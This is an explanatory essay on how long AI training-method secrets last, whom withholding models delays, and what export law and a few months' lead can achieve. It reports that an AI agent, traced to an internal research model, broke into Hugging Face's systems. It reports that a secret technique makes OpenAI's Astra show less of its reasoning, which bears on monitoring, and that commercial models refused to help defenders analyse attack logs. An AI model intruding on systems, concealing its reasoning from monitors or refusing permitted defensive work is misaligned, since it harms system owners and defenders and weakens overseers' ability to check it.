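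This evidence matters less for rediscovery than it might seem. A rival that wants an adequate substitute may need only a combination of old ideas, and the Navier–Stokes proofs also grew out of published work. Poor judgment about proposals also matters less when a quick experiment can show which one works. It would matter more for methods whose benefits appear only in very large training runs, because nobody can afford to try dozens of those.

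### Shorter secrets, and more of them

By making search easier, AI should shorten the life of most secrets. The hypothetical secret that lasts about 11 months when rediscovery, staff departures and theft are all possible would last about six and a half if AI made rediscovery four times as fast. If the developer had somehow stopped both theft and staff departures, the same speedup would cut the secret's life from four years to one. The best-guarded secrets would lose the most time, and extra security would protect a secret for less additional time than it used to.

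Followers can use AI to rediscover a secret method only if they have good enough models and the computing power to run them. OpenAI found its Navier–Stokes proof with a model significantly more capable than any it sold. If a leading model can rediscover a method in days, the method may stay secret until followers have a comparable model. In 2026, followers' models were measured at about three to eight months behind. A leader could lengthen that lag by keeping its best models for its own research.

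It could also discover new methods faster than before. The average number of secrets a leader holds at once equals the number it finds each year multiplied by the average life of each in years. This is Little's law, which also gives the average length of a queue. In these invented examples, only the followers' speed affects how long a secret lasts:

| | New methods a year | Average life | Secrets held at once |
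|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 12 | 6 months | 6 |
| Everyone searches twice as fast | 24 | 3 months | 6 |
| Leader four times as fast, followers twice | 48 | 3 months | 12 |

In the bottom row, each secret lasts three months, half as long as without AI, but the leader holds twelve secrets, twice as many. A government worried about one dangerous method would care how long each secret lasts, while a competitor would care how many the leader holds. If a dangerous ability requires many methods at once, the government would care about the number too, because a follower can't gain the ability until it has learned the last of them.

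Nobody outside the leading companies knows which row is most accurate. Raschka estimated in December that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. That gives no sign that the leaders are pulling away, but the estimate compares only released models.

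## Whom withholding delays, and at what cost

A secret that lasts only a few months can still help contain a dangerous capability if the people who would misuse it have to wait and others use the time to prepare. Who has to wait depends partly on what the developer withholds.

### A method, a model or a slower pace

A developer can keep a training method secret, keep a finished model off the market, or slow down its own research. These policies delay different people, though they are often discussed as if they were the same.

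A company can keep a training method secret and still sell the resulting model. OpenAI appears to be doing this with Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* describes a secret technique that improved the model's performance but also makes it reveal less of its "thinking". Other developers have to work out the technique themselves, while customers already have the capability.

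A company that withholds a model also keeps the capability from its customers. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies fear some of their unreleased models are too unsafe to release. But an unreleased model can still do harm. In July an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI's investigation traced the attack mainly to a research model it used only internally, according to Commey.

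In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two ways of slowing the company's own research. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that it could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (making it behave as its developers intend). It also promised that whenever it trains a model that outperforms all earlier ones, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help develop better ones.

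These measures may not slow progress much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it in place as AI took over more of the work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the same wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate is not independent support for Lifland's.

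Slowing down also reduces a developer's lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The more Chinese developers depend on new American models, the smaller the actual loss would be.

### Who gets a substitute first

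Commey asks whom a developer delays by restricting access to a model useful for both attack and defence. He compares sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, with scattered defenders, such as small organisations and volunteers who maintain widely used software. The adversaries may be able to steal the model, distil it or buy access through intermediaries, but the defenders often can't.

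In his model each group obtains an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ_S a year for the adversaries and λ_D for the defenders. To compare their access over the whole future, he gives later years less weight, using a discount rate ρ. A group with rate λ can then expect this much discounted time with the capability:

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A rises as λ rises, whatever the discount rate. Restriction therefore gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

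Commey's baseline rates for getting a substitute are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 years (1/0.95) and 1.43 years (1/0.70). Adversaries get a substitute about four and a half months sooner on average, but defenders would still get one first about 42 per cent of the time (0.70/1.65).

The same rates give each group's gain from immediate release. After one year of restriction, the chance that adversaries still have no substitute is e^(−0.95), or 39 per cent, so immediate release would add 39 per cent of the capability's full value to what they could expect to have by then. For defenders the figure is e^(−0.70), or 50 per cent, so release helps them more if the capability is equally useful to both groups.

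Commey assumed these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. If adversaries were the slower group, with a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release would add 82 per cent of the capability's value for adversaries and only 22 per cent of its value for defenders. Even at the baseline rates, release would add more to adversaries than to defenders at one year if the capability were worth more than about 1.3 times as much to adversaries.

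Even if the baseline rates were right, they would not be enough to justify release, because they leave out opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would never find a substitute themselves. Release would give opportunists nearly the whole capability. Nobody can recall weights once others have copied them, and defenders are no safer until they have used their access to build protections that work.

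Commey adds these factors in a larger model. At his baseline values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the AI model about 1.7 years early and then release the weights with safeguards. Immediate release with safeguards does almost as well, and permanent restriction does considerably worse. He then tried 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, and permanent restriction was best in 18 per cent of them. That share fell to 8 per cent when he narrowed the ranges and rose to 32 per cent when he widened them, so it mostly reflects his choice of ranges. Commey's model is more useful for showing what to measure than for choosing a policy.

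It also applies better to models than to methods. A hospital might use a released model to check its software, but it can't use a training recipe that requires thousands of chips. Publishing a method mainly helps other developers, and helps most defenders only when one of those developers offers them a model.

The Hugging Face attack shows how restrictions can hinder defenders. The company's staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers. This is one incident, and Commey points out that nobody has recorded how often such refusals happen or how long they delay defenders.

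### The case for keeping methods secret

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for guarding methods in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He expected future methods to be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute. He estimated that American export controls made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese developers, and argued that American companies were meanwhile letting methods of similar value leak. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin to make very advanced AI safe, but one or two months would leave none.

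He accepted that strict security would slow research, perhaps by 10 per cent. No company would want to slow down alone, but he thought the country would gain if they all adopted strict security. He also thought the secrets could be kept, because probably only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms keep their secrets, he wrote, although an hour's conversation could give away their advantage. The comparison is imperfect, because trading firms don't sell a product that rivals can test and learn from.

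*Situational Awareness* predicted that a few American companies would pull far ahead unless their methods leaked. Two years later, the measured lags were three to eight months. Leaks could have shortened them, but DeepSeek seems to have found its own way of training a reasoning model within four months of OpenAI's announcement, which better security at OpenAI would not have prevented. Aschenbrenner's figure of one or two years is plausible for a method worth ten times the compute, but only if followers can't find an adequate substitute.

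Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want secrecy for a different reason. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to be able to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Inspectors could enforce a halt by watching large collections of chips, but this becomes harder as methods improve, so Barnett and Scher suggest that governments and developers may have to restrict publication of the riskiest methods. They think protecting methods is probably more neglected than protecting weights.

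Their paper is a list of research questions, and it leaves open what the downsides of such restrictions would be and what anyone could do about a method that had already become known. Their plan also depends on wider secrecy than Aschenbrenner's. He wanted to keep methods from a few hostile governments, whereas a halt could fail if anyone with enough chips learned the method and used it in secret.

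### What secrecy costs

Computer security experts have long distrusted "security by obscurity", protecting a system mainly by hiding how it works. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals its design. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) examines what AI developers can learn from this tradition. The paper acknowledges that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder. But a company that relies on hiding it may feel safer than it is, and it loses outsiders' help in finding flaws.

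The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it after allowing time for a fix. Everyone affected then learns of the flaw, and other designers learn to avoid the same mistake.

This is a strong argument for letting outsiders examine an AI model's safeguards, but a weaker one for publishing training methods. Kerckhoffs could let the enemy have the design because the key stayed secret. A training method has no such key, so a rival that has the method needs only chips and skilled staff to use it.

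Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the maker can write one patch and send it to everybody. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that AI researchers shouldn't assume the same of their own work, since some misuses of AI have no patch. If a new method produces convincing fake videos, for instance, no patch can stop viewers from being fooled. In Commey's summary, the balance depends partly on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can absorb it and deploy a fix.

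Secrecy about methods can also keep outsiders from checking how safe a model is. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. With OpenAI's Astra, for example, outsiders need to know something about any technique that makes the model show less of its reasoning to judge whether the usual monitoring methods still work.

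Withholding also delays safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong with AI, but researchers outside the leading companies can't study models they can't access. It is hard for companies to publish their safety work and keep the rest secret, because the two overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made language models both easier to control and easier to sell.

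Another objection is that secrecy and restriction leave much power with a few companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his own company was winning the race. Commey adds that a company earns money from a restricted model whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. It may therefore restrict too much, since it keeps the revenue while the harm falls on defenders. A company can also release too much, for example to undercut a competitor's product, because other people suffer most of the harm from misuse.

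Independent inspection could reduce some of these harms without making any method public. In his first essay Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. This would make the company easier to scrutinize, provided it can't stop the evaluators from publishing bad news. It would do less for outside safety research, and the company would still decide who gets the model.

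### What export law covers

Governments can also restrict the spread of know-how by law. In July, Jamison (2026) discussed reports that China was considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced AI models. The Chinese government proposed such rules in October. They would cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would provide simpler licensing for new open-source exports.

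American law makes a similar exception. The Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of civilian technology with military uses, can apply to unpublished know-how as well as to goods. If a company explains controlled know-how to a foreign employee in California, the law can treat that conversation as an export to the employee's home country. The regulations don't cover published information or most basic research that scientists intend to publish.

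Unpublished know-how generally needs a licence only if it relates to something on the government's control list, or if the recipient or purpose is restricted. In January 2025 the government's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the list. Commey notes that the government announced in May, before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Even that rule covered finished weights but not the methods used to train them.

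Barnett and Scher list other laws that might serve as precedents. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government keep a patent application secret, as it did with thousands during the Second World War. But a company that guards a training method as a trade secret has no reason to apply for a patent. Under the "born secret" doctrine, American law treats certain information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to treat AI methods this way.

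Courts can also forbid publication in advance, though they rarely do, and the law can do little once a second person has the secret and is willing to publish it. In 1979 the American government got a court order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information from someone else.

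Neither the United States nor China can control what the other's developers publish. Commey observes that American limits on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it has already trained. In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese laboratories found to have built their models on "theft", as Fedasiuk (2026) recounts in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. Sanctions might discourage further copying, but they wouldn't take back what a company had already learned.

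### What a few months could buy

A small group can't train a leading model, so a secret training method delays it only by delaying a developer that would have released comparable weights. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the wait for comparable weights at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Once released, an open-weight model can be very cheap to run. Commey reports the institute's estimate that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Larger models are harder to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which a small group would have to rent.

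Those months matter if defenders use them to fix the flaws the group would attack. They have to find the flaws, write and test patches, and get users, including organisations with no security staff, to install them. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that the White House didn't say in the announcement how quickly anyone repairs the flaws.

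He also works out the chance that a defender with early access finishes in time. The defender must deploy its protection before adversaries get a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and the period of early access lasts τ years, the chance is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The table uses his baseline rate for adversaries, 0.95 a year. The first row uses his baseline rate for defenders, and the second assumes much slower defenders.

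| Average time to deploy protection | 3 months' early access | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 5 months | 42% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 years | 10% | 18% | 26% |

With six months' early access, the faster defenders succeed more than three times as often as the slower ones. Extending access to a year increases the faster group's success rate by a much smaller factor. Spending money on installing patches may therefore improve safety more than spending it on keeping the secret longer.

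Barnett and Scher doubt that defenders can keep up with biological weapons, because these look much easier to make than to defend against. A few months might be enough to patch a web browser, but developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population usually takes far longer.

A few months' lead over competitors can be worth a great deal of money, but it helps to contain a capability only if the leader uses the time for safety or security rather than to extend its lead. After some temporary slowdowns by developers in the summer of 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that developers needed to use the extra time for "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing". Anthropic has since said that it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens already moved. A company that does this alone risks losing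 its lead. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down by itself. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field.

A rival state is the hardest to delay, because it can combine spies, recruits and its own research. It may also need years to turn a new capability into weapons or military plans, so receiving a method a few months late might make little difference. Aschenbrenner thought months would become decisive once AI could rapidly improve itself. But a company would then need security close to the strictest of RAND's five levels, which could take years to set up.

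Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an agreement between the two countries. On either view, a few months of secrecy alone would not be enough, though it could give diplomats time to negotiate. But secrecy might make an agreement harder to reach, because each government would want to see what the other's developers were doing.
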